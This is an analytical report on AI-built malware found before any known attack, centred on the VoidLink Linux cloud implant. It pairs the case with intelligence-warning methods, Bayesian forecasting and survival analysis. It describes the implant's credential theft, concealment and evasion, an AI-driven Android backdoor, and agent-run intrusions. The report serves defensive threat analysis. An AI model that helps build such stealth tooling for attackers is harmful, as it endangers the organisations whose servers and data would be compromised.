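# AI-Built Attack Tools Found Before Use, and What They Say About Coming Attacks

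## What counts as an attack tool found before use

*Unveiling VoidLink* (Check Point Research, January 2026) described VoidLink, a toolkit for keeping hidden, long-term access to Linux servers in the cloud. The toolkit turned out to be largely AI-written, and Check Point reported no sign of real-world infections. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) reported that criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and that Google's discovery may have stopped the mass attack they were planning. What can an analyst learn from finds like these about future attacks?

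Both are finds before known use, meaning that someone discovered the tool before anyone had reported a victim. There may still have been victims, and VoidLink probably had some. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, later traced victims back to September 2025, but it could not rule out a red-team exercise, in which an organisation has people attack its own systems as a test. Such an exercise would not count as deployment, which means use against a real target without permission. Building a tool, testing it or storing it on a server does not count either.

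### Threat intelligence and its vocabulary

Most people who make these finds work in threat intelligence. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat intelligence* in its glossary as threat information that someone has aggregated, analysed or interpreted to give the context for a decision. IEEE's *Cyber threat intelligence* compares the work to that of national intelligence agencies, with malware samples and criminal forum chatter in place of troop movements and procurement records. A captured tool, like a list of malicious internet addresses, is only data. The intelligence is the forecast that someone builds from it about who is likely to attack a given organisation, and how. Security companies such as Check Point and Cisco publish much of this work, alongside software companies such as Google, government agencies and university groups.

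Malware is software made to harm a computer's owner or give an outsider control. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, or an exploit for such a flaw. NIST's definition of *zero day attack* also covers flaws in hardware. A proof of concept is code that shows a technique can work but is not ready for use in real attacks. Malware running on a victim's machine usually contacts a command-and-control server, a computer that attackers use to send orders and may also use to receive stolen data.

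VirusTotal is a public service where people upload suspicious files to be checked by dozens of antivirus programs. Paying customers can also search the collection, as VirusTotal explains in *How it works*, and researchers do so constantly. Telemetry is the data a security company receives from the machines and networks it protects. A company that reports no infections is usually describing its own telemetry, which gives only a narrow view. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared the indicators (clues such as server addresses and file fingerprints) that two leading vendors sold to customers. For 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was between 2.5% and 4.0%. The few shared indicators reached the slower vendor about a month after the faster one. A vendor may see more than it sells, but one company's report of no victims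 is still weak evidence that there are none.

### From first idea to wide use

In development, the first stage, someone decides what the tool should do, then writes it, commissions it or adapts existing code. In testing, the developer checks that it runs and perhaps whether security products detect it. Staging means putting the tool where an attacker can reach it during an operation, typically on a rented or hijacked server. Deployment begins when the tool is used against its first victim. Wide use follows if the owner attacks many targets, or if other people buy, steal or copy the tool.

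The order is less strict than this suggests, because developers often rework a tool after it fails. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020, updated since) reports that during the December 2025 attacks on Polish energy companies, the victims' security software caught the attackers' data-wiping malware, and the attackers altered it and tried again the same day. A researcher who finds an unfinished version may therefore be looking at a tool that has never been used or at a new version of one already in use.

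Two standard models place these steps differently. The older is the kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin set out in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin that draws on intrusions between 2004 and 2010. It divides an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The attacker has to complete every phase, so a defender who blocks one of them stops the attack. Weaponization here means only coupling a remote-access program with an exploit to make something deliverable, such as a booby-trapped PDF. Writing the remote-access program has no phase of its own. The chain also starts with the choice of a target, so it fits poorly with a tool that somebody builds for sale before there is any target.

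The other model, ATT&CK, covers preparation more fully. It is a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Under "Resource Development", MITRE lists developing capabilities, obtaining them (by purchase, theft or download) and staging them. Access to generative AI has its own entry among the things attackers obtain.

| Stage | Kill chain | ATT&CK | Who might see a trace |
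|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Mostly before the chain; weaponization covers the final assembly | Develop Capabilities, Obtain Capabilities | An AI company whose model helped; anyone who comes across an exposed server |
| Testing | No phase | No entry of its own | Public scanning services |
| Staging | No phase | Stage Capabilities | Hosting companies; researchers who scan the internet |
| First victim | Delivery onwards | Initial Access and later tactics | The victim and its security company |
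| Wide use | The same phases, target after target | The same tactics | Many victims and companies |

Defenders rarely see the upper rows because they monitor their own networks, and attackers write malware elsewhere. MITRE accordingly concedes that preventive controls do little against malware development. *Detection of Develop Capabilities* (2025) lists only two kinds of sources to check, malware repositories and internet scans. MITRE advises defenders to concentrate on later stages.

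Hutchins and colleagues describe the same difficulty from the defenders' side. Most detections reveal a little about a single phase, and analysts then work backwards to reconstruct the earlier ones. In their case study, attackers sent Lockheed Martin three malicious e-mails in March 2009. The third carried a zero-day exploit for PowerPoint, which Microsoft did not publicly acknowledge until ten days later. The defenders still recognised the attackers, who had reused an internet address and the same backdoor. Studying the tools closely had worked, but everything the team knew about weaponization came from attachments the attackers had already delivered.

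This also skews the historical record. MITRE lists more than forty groups and campaigns as examples of malware development, and researchers know about them because they attacked someone. A tool that its builder abandoned is unlikely to appear on such a list, so nobody can use the list to work out what share of tools ever reach a victim.

### Where early finds come from

**Uploaded samples.** Some developers test unfinished work on public services, where researchers can find it. *Needles in a Haystack*, by Graziano, Canali and colleagues, examined about 32 million submissions made between 2006 and 2013 to Anubis, a public sandbox (a service that runs a suspicious program in isolation and records what it does). The researchers discarded bulk submissions and files that the security company Symantec or VirusTotal had already seen, and after some further filtering had 121,856 candidates. They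 then looked for clusters of near-identical files submitted within days of each other, as happens when a programmer repeatedly makes small changes and tests the result. Their prototype identified thousands of probable development cases, including backdoors and keyloggers.

An upload gives the researcher the code and a latest possible date for its creation, but seldom the reason it was uploaded. In their conference slides, Graziano and colleagues listed samples from famous campaigns that had reached the sandbox before anyone disclosed the campaign: one month before for Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, 43 months for the espionage group APT1 and 44 for the spying toolkit Regin. The sender might have been the developer. It might equally have been an analyst puzzled by a file on a victim's computer, or an automatic protection system, in which case the attack had already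 begun. Graziano later added that security companies had usually detected such files within hours but had mislabelled them and failed to connect them with their campaigns. The 43 months therefore measure how long the APT1 samples went unrecognised, and are weak evidence of when the tools were first used.

Searches of the public collection also miss files that never enter it. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes a service that does not share customers' files with third parties and normally deletes them after a day.

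**Exposed servers.** Developers sometimes leave a working directory open to the internet. Researchers who find one may get source code, plans and dated test results, which reveal far more than a compiled file. In Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the evidence that AI wrote most of the code came from such a directory, and the researchers called this kind of access "a visibility we almost never get". Such finds depend on a developer's carelessness. Plans also show what the developer intended to build, but that doesn't establish whom they meant to attack.

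**AI companies' account records.** A company that hosts a model can see an attack tool before anyone else, while the user is still asking for the code. Google watched APT27, a group linked to China, use its Gemini model to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relays for hiding where an intrusion comes from. But each company sees only its own service. Google does not believe that the criminals with the zero-day used Gemini, so Gemini's records would not have exposed them. Users can also lie about their purpose, and attackers who run models on their own hardware leave no account to inspect. That last gap may be smaller than it sounds, because most attackers prefer mainstream commercial models to ones they host themselves, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026).

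Sellers advertise attack tools on criminal forums, listing the price, what the tool is supposed to do and the kind of customer it is meant for. It can be hard to tell whether an advertised tool works until someone obtains the code, and private sales never appear on the forums. Still, the market is active, and Check Point Research found phishing kits for sale with a language model built in.

**Leaks** happen when a thief, an insider or the developer publishes a tool. Researchers then often have the finished code, and sometimes its manual, but they may not learn whether the previous owner had already used it. Everyone else, including attackers, also has the code, so a leak changes the chance of later attacks in a way that a sample that a researcher keeps private does not.

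In all five sources, a tool is more likely to appear if its developer was careless or unlucky. Skilled developers who test in private and keep their servers closed are therefore under-represented, and their tools might well do the most damage.

### AI-built, AI-integrated, AI-run

"AI malware" can mean several things, and they leave different traces. An AI-built tool is one whose code an AI model largely wrote. The finished tool may run without AI, and Check Point Research warns that the model's role is often invisible in it. VoidLink is an AI-built tool, and Cisco Talos saw no sign that its operators used AI tools during their intrusions.

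AI-integrated malware queries a model while it runs. It may or may not also be AI-built. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security company ESET first identified, sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model and turns the answer into taps and swipes. Malware of this kind needs a connection to a model, which gives the model's provider a chance to notice it and cut it off.

In an attack run by AI agents, the AI does the hands-on work of the intrusion, choosing each step based on the results of the last. Google described a suspected Chinese group that used two agent-based security-testing tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Such an attack may involve no new malware for researchers to find beforehand. If more attackers work this way, the number of newly found tools could stay flat while AI-run attacks increase.

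### What a find might predict

A leading indicator is something observable that tends to change before the outcome of interest, regularly enough to support a forecast. In economics, for example, building permits tend to rise before construction does. The interval between the sign and the event is the lead time, and a warning is useful only if defenders can act within it. How far a find should shift a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the find is if an attack is coming than if none is. To estimate this ratio, analysts must first specify which event the find is meant to predict.

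The predicted attack could be one in which somebody uses the discovered code, or a recognisable descendant, against a real victim. This is the narrowest prediction and the easiest to check, because investigators can compare code. But discovery can change whether the tool is used. Once Google had told the software's maker about the zero-day, the exploit was worth less to its owners, and if they never use it, that will not show that they never meant to. A tool without victims today may also have some next year.

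The coming attack could involve any tool of the same kind, used by anyone. Disclosure is less likely to prevent this, since blocking one AI-built framework does not stop another developer from making the next. Cisco Talos made a forecast of this sort when it wrote that implants that request new tools from an AI agent during an attack would not be surprising. It is hard to decide how broadly to define the kind of tool. "AI-built malware" is so broad that further cases are almost certain, whereas a forecast about "AI-built frameworks for Linux clouds" is specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong.

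It could also be the number or severity of attacks overall, which is what most people outside the field want to know and what a single find helps least to predict. New tools often replace old ones. Cisco Talos assesses, with medium confidence, that the group it saw using VoidLink has been active since at least 2019, years before the tool existed. If the group merely replaced another toolkit with VoidLink, the number of attacks did not change. Severity could still rise, because a stealthier tool gives intruders longer inside each network, and a count of incidents would not show that.

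## How warning analysis weighs a capability whose use is unknown

Long before security researchers faced this problem, military intelligence analysts could often see that a rival had the means to attack and had to judge whether it would. Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) condenses a classified textbook she wrote on such judgements in the early 1970s, after about twenty-five years in American warning intelligence. Her cases involve armies and missiles, but much of the reasoning also applies to attack tools.

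### Capability and intent

Defence analysts often describe a threat as capability multiplied by intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced the formula to a 1958 paper in which the political scientist J. David Singer discussed disarmament and wrote "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Because the terms are multiplied, the perceived threat is zero if either one is zero. Greenhough gives the example of the end of the Cold War, when the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent but not the capability.

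The terms have no units, so nobody can calculate a forecast from them. The formula is more useful as a reminder that an analyst who has taken a tool apart has estimated only its capability. The developer's intent is still unknown, which doesn't mean it is zero. The developer might have wanted to attack someone, sell the tool, test an employer's defences or see whether an AI model could write it.

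One response is to prepare for whatever the adversary can do, regardless of intent. Field commanders have long followed this rule, and Grabo blames the near-disaster in Korea in November 1950 on a failure to follow it. Chinese troops had appeared in Korea by late October, but American and allied forces kept advancing towards the Chinese border and prepared no defences, because their commanders presumed that China did not intend to intervene. A month later the Chinese launched a massive offensive.

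The rule suits defenders whose precautions require few resources. A company that learns of a toolkit for hiding on Linux servers can search its own machines without knowing who wrote the toolkit or why. Grabo likewise thinks officials are most receptive to early warnings based on limited evidence when they can take a first step at little risk.

If analysts apply this rule to everything and warn on capability alone, however, they will warn constantly and people will stop listening. Researchers publish proofs of concept, companies sell security-testing tools, and a programmer can ask an AI model to write more. People can stop listening even when the source is excellent. From November 1939, Hans Oster, a German counterintelligence officer, told the Dutch about nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking them. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times. Oster gave a week's notice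 of the real date, 10 May 1940, and the Dutch did not even alert their forces.

In Grabo's view, a build-up of capability is often the best evidence of intent, because states seldom pay for a large military build-up unless they expect to use it. An attack becomes more probable as the build-up grows and departs further from routine. In the spring of 1944, German generals could reasonably conclude from the build-up across the Channel that the Allies meant to invade.

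A capability is stronger evidence that its owner intends to use it when it took a lot of money, effort or risk to acquire. An AI-built tool may have taken very little, and people make things that are easy to build out of curiosity. Working code on its own is therefore weaker evidence of intent than an army on a border. The evidence is stronger if the owner has gone further, for example by renting servers, obtaining stolen passwords or drawing up a list of named targets.

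Reading intent from early preparations also faces a theoretical objection. *The Identification of Enemy Intentions Through Observation of Long Lead-Time Military Preparations* presents a simple model of rivals who can prepare slowly in advance or quickly at short notice. In this model, a rival that expects more danger may increase or reduce its slow preparations, depending partly on how easily quick ones can replace them. If AI models let attackers write tools in days, attackers have less reason to build them early, so finding few tools over a given period is less reassuring.

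Capability is also only one of five things Grabo would check before forecasting an attack. The other four are whether the adversary's leaders are committed to their objective, whether force could achieve it, whether they have run out of political options, and whether they can tolerate the risk. An analyst studying an anonymous tool may not know whose leaders to assess.

### Indicator lists and leading indicators

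Around 1948, American intelligence agencies began to list the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. Grabo calls such a step an *indicator*, and information that an adversary is taking it an *indication*. A modern list could include the indicator "The attacker places a tool on a rented server", and finding the tool there would be an indication.

Agencies compiled their lists of preparations for an attack using general logic, knowledge of the adversary's doctrine and, where they could, its behaviour in a recent crisis. A crisis that had ended in fighting was most useful because its preparations were certainly real. A major crisis might involve only a small fraction of the listed steps, and collectors would observe fewer still. Grabo insists that ticking off items alone has never produced a warning. The agencies eventually dropped some very early preparations from their lists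 because they were doubtful signs of an attack. Grabo gives the start of a submarine-building programme as an example of a step that is too remote. Writing malware may often be just as remote from an attack.

Analysts are worst at predicting when an attack will come. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had been at the border since early May. In autumn 1969, American analysts forecast a North Vietnamese offensive in Laos every week for eight weeks, then dropped the forecast because readers had begun to question it. They renewed it in mid-January, and the offensive came a month later. Grabo advises analysts to concentrate on whether an adversary is preparing to attack and, if someone presses them for a date, to give a range.

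Economists ask for more regularity before they rely on a leading indicator. The *Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, has six criteria, including conformity to past business cycles and consistency of timing. The OECD checks how far ahead of the economy an indicator turns and how consistent that lead is. It also looks for false signals, which it calls extra cycles, and for turns in the economy that the indicator missed, which it calls missing cycles. The OECD aims for a lead of six to nine months in its own composite indicators, which signal turning points but do not measure how far the economy will rise or fall.

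Forecasters can reduce false signals by requiring two conditions at once. The Conference Board's *US Leading Indicators* (2025) signals a recession only when an index of leading indicators is shrinking at an annual rate of more than 4.1% over six months and a measure of how widespread gains are among the index's components is at 50 or lower. But a stricter rule may miss a real recession.

Finds of attack tools would be hard to test in the same way. Someone would have to count finds with no later attack and attacks with no earlier find, as well as the memorable cases in which an attack followed a find. The search effort would also have to stay fairly constant, because more researchers will find more tools even if attackers aren't building more.

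### Putting a forecast into words

An analyst who can't meet an economist's standard can still say how likely an attack seems, but words alone can be misunderstood. Grabo recounts that Sherman Kent, who worked on US national intelligence estimates, asked people what they meant by "probable", "unlikely" and similar terms. Even colleagues who had written estimates together interpreted the terms quite differently.

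*Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, is a directive to American intelligence agencies from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It assigns probability ranges to seven terms: "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts may use "probable" in place of "likely", but Grabo's older table puts "probable" at 60–90%, so a reader still needs to know which scale an analyst is using.

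Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes the basis for a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic and the analyst's understanding of the subject. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could take "high confidence" to mean "very likely", when an analyst might have high confidence that an attack is unlikely. For a newly found tool, the two statements might read: "This tool is unlikely to be used against a bank within six months. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have one company's telemetry and do not know who built the tool."

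The directive doesn't define what separates high confidence from moderate or low, so the label is much less exact than the probability. The explanation after "because" is more informative than the label. ODNI also asks analysts to name, where appropriate, the indicators that would change their judgement. In this case, one might be a list of banks on the developer's server.

### How far a find should move the forecast

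Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a forecast. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the find = odds before the find × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so a 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

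Grabo would have the analyst start by defining the possible outcomes and setting a time limit. In the two invented examples that follow, an analyst estimates a 20% chance of an attack on a certain industry within six months.

Researchers then find a prototype of a common kind. The analyst thinks they would have a 90% chance of finding one if an attack were coming and a 60% chance even if not, because students and security researchers write such prototypes all the time. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. This raises the odds of an attack from 0.25 to 0.375, and the forecast from 20% to only 27%.

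Suppose instead that they find a finished tool staged on a server beside a list of targets in the industry. Attackers usually hide such tools, so researchers would have only a 30% chance of finding one even if an attack were coming. If no attack were coming, the chance would be 3%. The ratio of these two chances is 10, which raises the odds of an attack to 2.5 and the forecast to 71%. On ODNI's scale, an attack would be "likely" given the staged tool but "unlikely" given the prototype.

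Of 1,000 such six-month periods, 200 would contain an attack. Researchers would find a prototype in 180 of those 200 and in 480 of the other 800, so an attack would follow in 180 of the 660 periods with a prototype. They would find a staged tool in 60 of the 200 and in 24 of the 800, so an attack would follow in 60 of the 84 periods with a staged tool.

| Invented example, starting from 20% | Chance of a find if an attack is coming | Chance of a find if not | Forecast after a find | Forecast after a search with no find |
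|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common prototype | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Staged tool with target list | 30% | 3% | 71% | 15% |

The last column shows that finding the prototype barely raises the probability of an attack. Failing to find one would lower it considerably, because researchers nearly always find a prototype when an attack is coming. Finding the staged tool matters much more, but a search that finds nothing lowers the probability only slightly, since attackers usually keep such tools hidden.

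The forecast is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. The 3% is especially hard to estimate, since it covers authorised security tests, abandoned projects and anything else that might resemble preparation for an attack. If the true figure were 10%, the ratio would drop to 3 and the forecast to 43%. The starting probability matters just as much. If it were 2%, the staged tool would raise the forecast only to 17%. Analysts can look to base rates for a starting probability, such as how often attackers exploit published flaws.

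The effect of several reports also depends on whether they are independent. Three independent finds of common prototypes would raise the forecast from 20% to 46%. If three companies describe the same sample, that counts as one find, and the forecast should rise only to 27%. For three prototypes by one developer, the forecast should be somewhere between those two figures.

Warning analysts have tried the method on real cases, though mostly in hindsight. Grabo describes a study that applied Bayes' rule to the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The odds it calculated for mid-September were more than 3 to 1 against the Soviet Union bringing strategic missiles into Cuba. By the end of the first week of October, a week before the Americans discovered the missiles, the odds were even. The evidence from those three weeks therefore had a combined likelihood ratio of more than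 3, though it included nothing as decisive as a photograph of a missile.

Grabo was only partly persuaded. Hindsight makes it easier to choose the relevant reports, and an analyst who dislikes the answer can adjust the ratios until the result matches the original hunch. She thought the method was useful mainly because it makes people examine each piece of evidence and explain where they disagree. She also cautioned against judging a warning by its odds alone. A 27% chance of losing a hospital network's records may justify more work than a 71% chance of a defaced website.

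### Tools that nobody has used yet

Any base rate for tools found before known use has to account for those that are still unused, some of which researchers may have found only last month. Statisticians call these cases right-censored, meaning that the event, here the tool's use, had not happened when the study ended but could still happen later.

Suppose researchers found ten attack tools and tracked them until a fixed date. Attackers used four of them, at 1, 3, 6 and 12 months after discovery. The other six were still unused when the study ended, 2, 4, 5, 9, 18 and 24 months after discovery. Four out of ten is 40%, but that figure counts a tool found two months before the study ended as one that attackers will never use. Leaving out the four unused tools observed for less than a year raises the figure to four out of six, or 67%. That is probably too high, because a recently found tool would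 then count only if attackers had already used it.

A survival curve includes data from every tool for as long as researchers watched it. Each time a tool is first used, the statistician counts the tools that were still unused and under observation until then, and calculates the share that remained unused afterwards. Multiplying these shares together gives the curve.

| Months after the find | Unused tools under observation | Tools used at that point | Share remaining unused | Running product |
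|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 63% |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 42% |

Attackers use an estimated 58% of such tools within a year. The estimate is very rough because there are so few tools, and the final drop in the share of unused tools, from 63% to 42%, comes from a single tool among three. The curve stops at 24 months because nobody had watched any tool for longer, so it does not show that the remaining 42% are safe.

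The method also assumes that tools with short observation periods face the same risk as the others. This could easily be wrong for AI-built tools if those found this year are more capable than those found two years ago. The curve tracks first known use, so investigators who discover an earlier victim have to move that tool's date of first use back. If that victim was attacked before the tool was found, the tool did not belong in the study.

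### How the record misleads

Tools by careless developers are overrepresented among finds, which can badly distort a base rate. In an invented example, careless developers build 50 tools and careful developers build another 50. Attackers will eventually use 5 of the careless developers' tools and 25 of the careful developers', or 30% overall. If researchers find 40% of the careless developers' tools before use but only 4% of the careful developers', they will have 22 tools. About three of those, or 14%, will go on to reach a victim, which is less than half the true rate. Finds can also overstate the rate. A search of rented servers, for example, turns up tools that someone has already staged, which are probably closer to use than most.

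The strength of "no victims seen" as evidence depends on whose telemetry the researchers searched, as the case of VoidLink showed. If there is an even chance that attackers are already using a tool, and a company would notice such use 30% of the time, then seeing nothing lowers the chance that the tool is in use only from 50% to 41%. With telemetry good enough to notice use 90% of the time, the chance would fall to 9%. Readers of a company's report seldom know which detection rate is closer to the truth.

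A good record of all-clears doesn't prove that the next one will be right. Grabo estimates that things are fairly normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst who reported every day that all was normal would usually be right, even with no information. Good intelligence coverage can also make analysts overconfident. Western agencies believed they could see more in East Berlin than anywhere else in the communist world, and expected any plan to leak. Yet the closing of the border in August 1961 surprised them almost completely.

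When discovery prevents an attack, a correct warning looks false. The United States did not attack the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in October 1962 because the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. Grabo argues that Soviet leaders agreed because they thought an attack was likely, and that they were right. Yet if an analyst in Moscow had forecast an American attack, the forecast would have been recorded as wrong. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues more generally that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure.

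After researchers find an attack tool, it may go unused because a hosting company closed the server or because antivirus programs now recognise the code. A statistician can't treat such a tool as one whose observation ended early, because its discovery made it less likely to be used. A survival curve, which here shows how long tools go unused, then describes tools that researchers have exposed, and tools that nobody has found may be more dangerous.

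A forecaster who wrongly predicted an attack can also excuse the error by claiming that defenders prevented it. To guard against this, forecasters can write down in advance which countermeasures would count as prevention. They can also make separate forecasts for what will happen if defenders act and if they don't, although they can check only one of the two against events.

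## Two AI-built tools reported before any known attack

In December 2025, Check Point Research found a small group of Linux malware files that it had never seen before, belonging to a tool called VoidLink. On an infected server, VoidLink identifies the cloud provider, collects passwords and access keys, and hides its own files and network connections from the administrator. It also checks for security products and behaves more cautiously if it finds any. The operator controls it from a web page in Chinese and can add functions from a menu of 37 plugins.

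The files looked unfinished. Many still contained debugging information, which developers usually remove before they release a program. One plugin was a test that did nothing, and another would not have worked. When Check Point published its analysis on 13 January 2026, it had seen no real-world infections. It couldn't tell whether the developers had built VoidLink for criminals, for a single customer or for companies that test security legally. Check Point did not mention AI, and it credited the work to developers who had great technical expertise and knew several programming languages well.

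### How the story came out

A week later, Check Point Research published a second report, based on files the developer had left on an exposed server. The earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025, set out a 20-week schedule for three teams, each working in its own programming language. The teams probably never existed. Check Point concluded that one person had directed TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI coding assistant, which drew up the plans and then wrote nearly all the code. According to a test record from 4 December, VoidLink already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. If all of that code was written after 27 November, the project had grown by more than 12,000 lines a day. By 4 December someone had also uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal, and Check Point's research started from that copy.

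On 10 February, Boyd, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) reported for Cisco Talos in *New threat actor, UAT-9921, leverages VoidLink framework in campaigns* that VoidLink had victims. A group they named UAT-9921 had broken into servers with stolen passwords or through flaws in Java software. It installed VoidLink's command-and-control software on those servers and used them to scan for further targets. Most victims were technology companies, and some were financial firms. The activity ran from September 2025 into January 2026.

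The events became public in roughly the reverse of the order in which they happened.

| When it happened | Event | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Earliest VoidLink victims known to Cisco Talos | 10 February 2026 |
| 27 November 2025 | Earliest AI-written plan | 20 January 2026 |
| By 4 December 2025 | The planned version works, and a copy is on VirusTotal | 20 January 2026 |
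| December 2025 | Check Point identifies unfinished samples | 13 January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Latest activity reported by Cisco Talos | 10 February 2026 |

### What the Talos report overturned

Check Point's January statement was accurate as worded, but readers who took it to mean that nobody was using VoidLink were probably wrong. Something similar happened in 2024, when researchers found FrostyGoop, malware for industrial controls that attackers had already used.

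The AI-written plans for VoidLink date from late November, so nobody can have used code written to those plans against a victim in September. Cisco Talos noticed the mismatch and assessed that the activity it had traced involved version 1.0, whereas the plans Check Point published were for version 2.0. If so, the two companies' findings do not conflict, and the September victims encountered an older tool with the same name.

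The planning files don't show whether version 1.0 was also AI-built. They indicate that the developer gave the AI a small existing codebase, which it rewrote from end to end. That codebase may have been all or part of version 1.0, though neither company has confirmed this. If it was, the speed Check Point reports would be somewhat less startling, because the AI would have been replacing a tool that already had a design and users. Talos describes VoidLink in general as the product of an AI coding environment and doesn't separate the versions. It also mentions a development time of around two months, while Check Point says the first working implant (the part that runs on a victim's machine) appeared in under a week. The two figures may measure different things, since the developer kept adding components after that first week.

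The later victims could have been infected with version 2.0. It was working by 4 December and Talos saw activity into January, so UAT-9921 had at least four weeks to switch. The group also seems to be close to the developer. Its operators had source code for some of VoidLink's modules and tools for communicating with the implants without the usual server. A group with that kind of access could probably have had the new version early. But Talos does not say which version the December and January victims had.

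Talos could not rule out a red-team exercise, because VoidLink has oversight features. The software records its operators' actions and has three levels of user, including a "Viewer". Talos rarely sees such features in similar tools, and considers them crucial for operations that need legal and corporate oversight. A firm that carries out authorised attacks for clients would want them. But Talos found victims in more than one industry, and the group scanned whole blocks of internet addresses with no apparent interest in particular targets. A hired tester's contract normally limits which systems it may test. The oversight features are also weaker evidence than they would be in a tool designed by people, because an AI model asked for a professional platform might add user roles and audit logs even if nobody requested them.

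In September, Waqas (2026) reported in *CrowdStrike Links AI-Generated PhantomRaven Malware to Bug Bounty Hunter* that the security company CrowdStrike had connected PhantomRaven to a person who hunts for security flaws in return for rewards. The malware contained AI-written code and had tried to compromise company systems. Such a person might mean no harm, but the attempts still count as deployment if the companies had not given permission.

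### Looking for a victim of the AI-built version

*Illuminating VoidLink*, published by Elastic Security Labs in March 2026, makes the most direct claim that attackers have used the AI-built code. Elastic had obtained source code, compiled files and scripts for VoidLink's rootkit, the component that conceals an intruder by changing what the operating system reports. It wrote that the developers had tested and refined the rootkit "across real targets". Its main evidence was two internet addresses at the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud, which appeared in the usage examples of a script for controlling infected machines.

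Elastic labels both addresses as the operator's in the closing list of technical details in its analysis, so they do not identify a victim. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) had already found one of them in January, inside the small program that starts a VoidLink infection. That program downloads the rest of the malware from the server at that address. A developer who used the same address in an example for the control script may simply have been testing the rootkit on that server.

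According to Talos, UAT-9921 puts its command-and-control servers on machines it has broken into, so an "operator" address could belong to a victim. Nobody has shown that either of these addresses does.

The rest of Elastic's findings are good evidence of testing. The collection includes modules compiled for particular versions of Linux and about ten successive attempts to hide network connections from a single administrative tool. A boot script searches for malware that runs only in memory and has the rootkit hide it, so the developer clearly expected to use the rootkit alongside another implant. These findings are equally consistent with attacks on real companies and with a developer working on a few rented servers. Elastic names no organisation that found the rootkit on its machines.

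In *VoidLink: Dissecting an AI-Generated C2 Implant*, Rhys Downing of the security company Ontinue also argues that VoidLink is more than a proof of concept, calling it "a deployable implant with real C2 infrastructure behind it" (C2 is short for command and control). The description may well be right, but the analysis adds no new case, because the file Downing examined has the same fingerprint as one that Check Point had published on 13 January. Downing treats the file as a finished product and takes its leftover debugging messages as a sign that the developer did little manual cleanup. If the file was one of the unfinished builds that Check Point described, the messages are less surprising.

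The AI-built version has no publicly confirmed victim in any of these analyses, but one of the victims Talos has already counted could easily have been infected with it. To settle this, Talos or a victim would have to publish the fingerprint of a file from an infected server, with a date, and match it to the code in the exposed directory.

### Telling from code that AI wrote it

VoidLink is an unusual chance to check how much analysts can learn about AI authorship from a program alone, because the developer's files became public soon afterwards.

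On 13 January, Check Point took VoidLink's quality as a sign of expert developers. Three days later, Sysdig examined the compiled files and estimated a 70–80% probability that AI had assisted. Debugging messages had an identical format in every module, and components with different functions carried the same version number. A template for fake responses contained the name "John Doe", a placeholder common in the examples language models train on. Sysdig also saw signs of a human expert, including precise comments in Chinese and knowledge of a change Linux developers had made to the system's core. It thought a skilled person had probably designed VoidLink and used AI to speed up the routine parts.

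Four days after that, Check Point published the planning files. Sysdig had been right that AI was involved but, if Check Point's account is correct, had underestimated how much of the work the AI did. The style of the code was a better guide to whether the developer used AI than to how much the developer depended on it.

Check Point's evidence that AI built VoidLink comes from planning documents and an experiment, not from the code's style. The AI-written plans included detailed rules for laying out the code, and the recovered source code follows them so closely that Check Point saw little room for doubt. Its researchers then gave the plans to a model in the same coding environment, and the model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. The experiment shows that a model could have built VoidLink from those documents but doesn't prove that one did, and Check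 Point never had the full conversation between the developer and the AI. Still, the speed of the work is hard to explain if a model didn't write the code, particularly if there was only one developer.

One source file in Elastic's material begins with a list of changes in five numbered phases, from fixing security problems to adding defences, and each change in the code has a matching number. Elastic thought this looked like the record of a user asking a model for one type of improvement after another. Another comment explains that a three-line loop performs decryption, which an experienced programmer would see at a glance. Other comments show an approach being proposed and rejected, then another being tried. Elastic concluded that a person set the requirements and ran tests on real systems, while a model wrote the first drafts and the fixes.

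Downing also found numbered phases in the compiled implant. The numbers run up to 8, but there is no phase 7 and two different functions are labelled phase 5. A model could easily make such mistakes if it wrote the parts in response to separate requests without checking them against each other.

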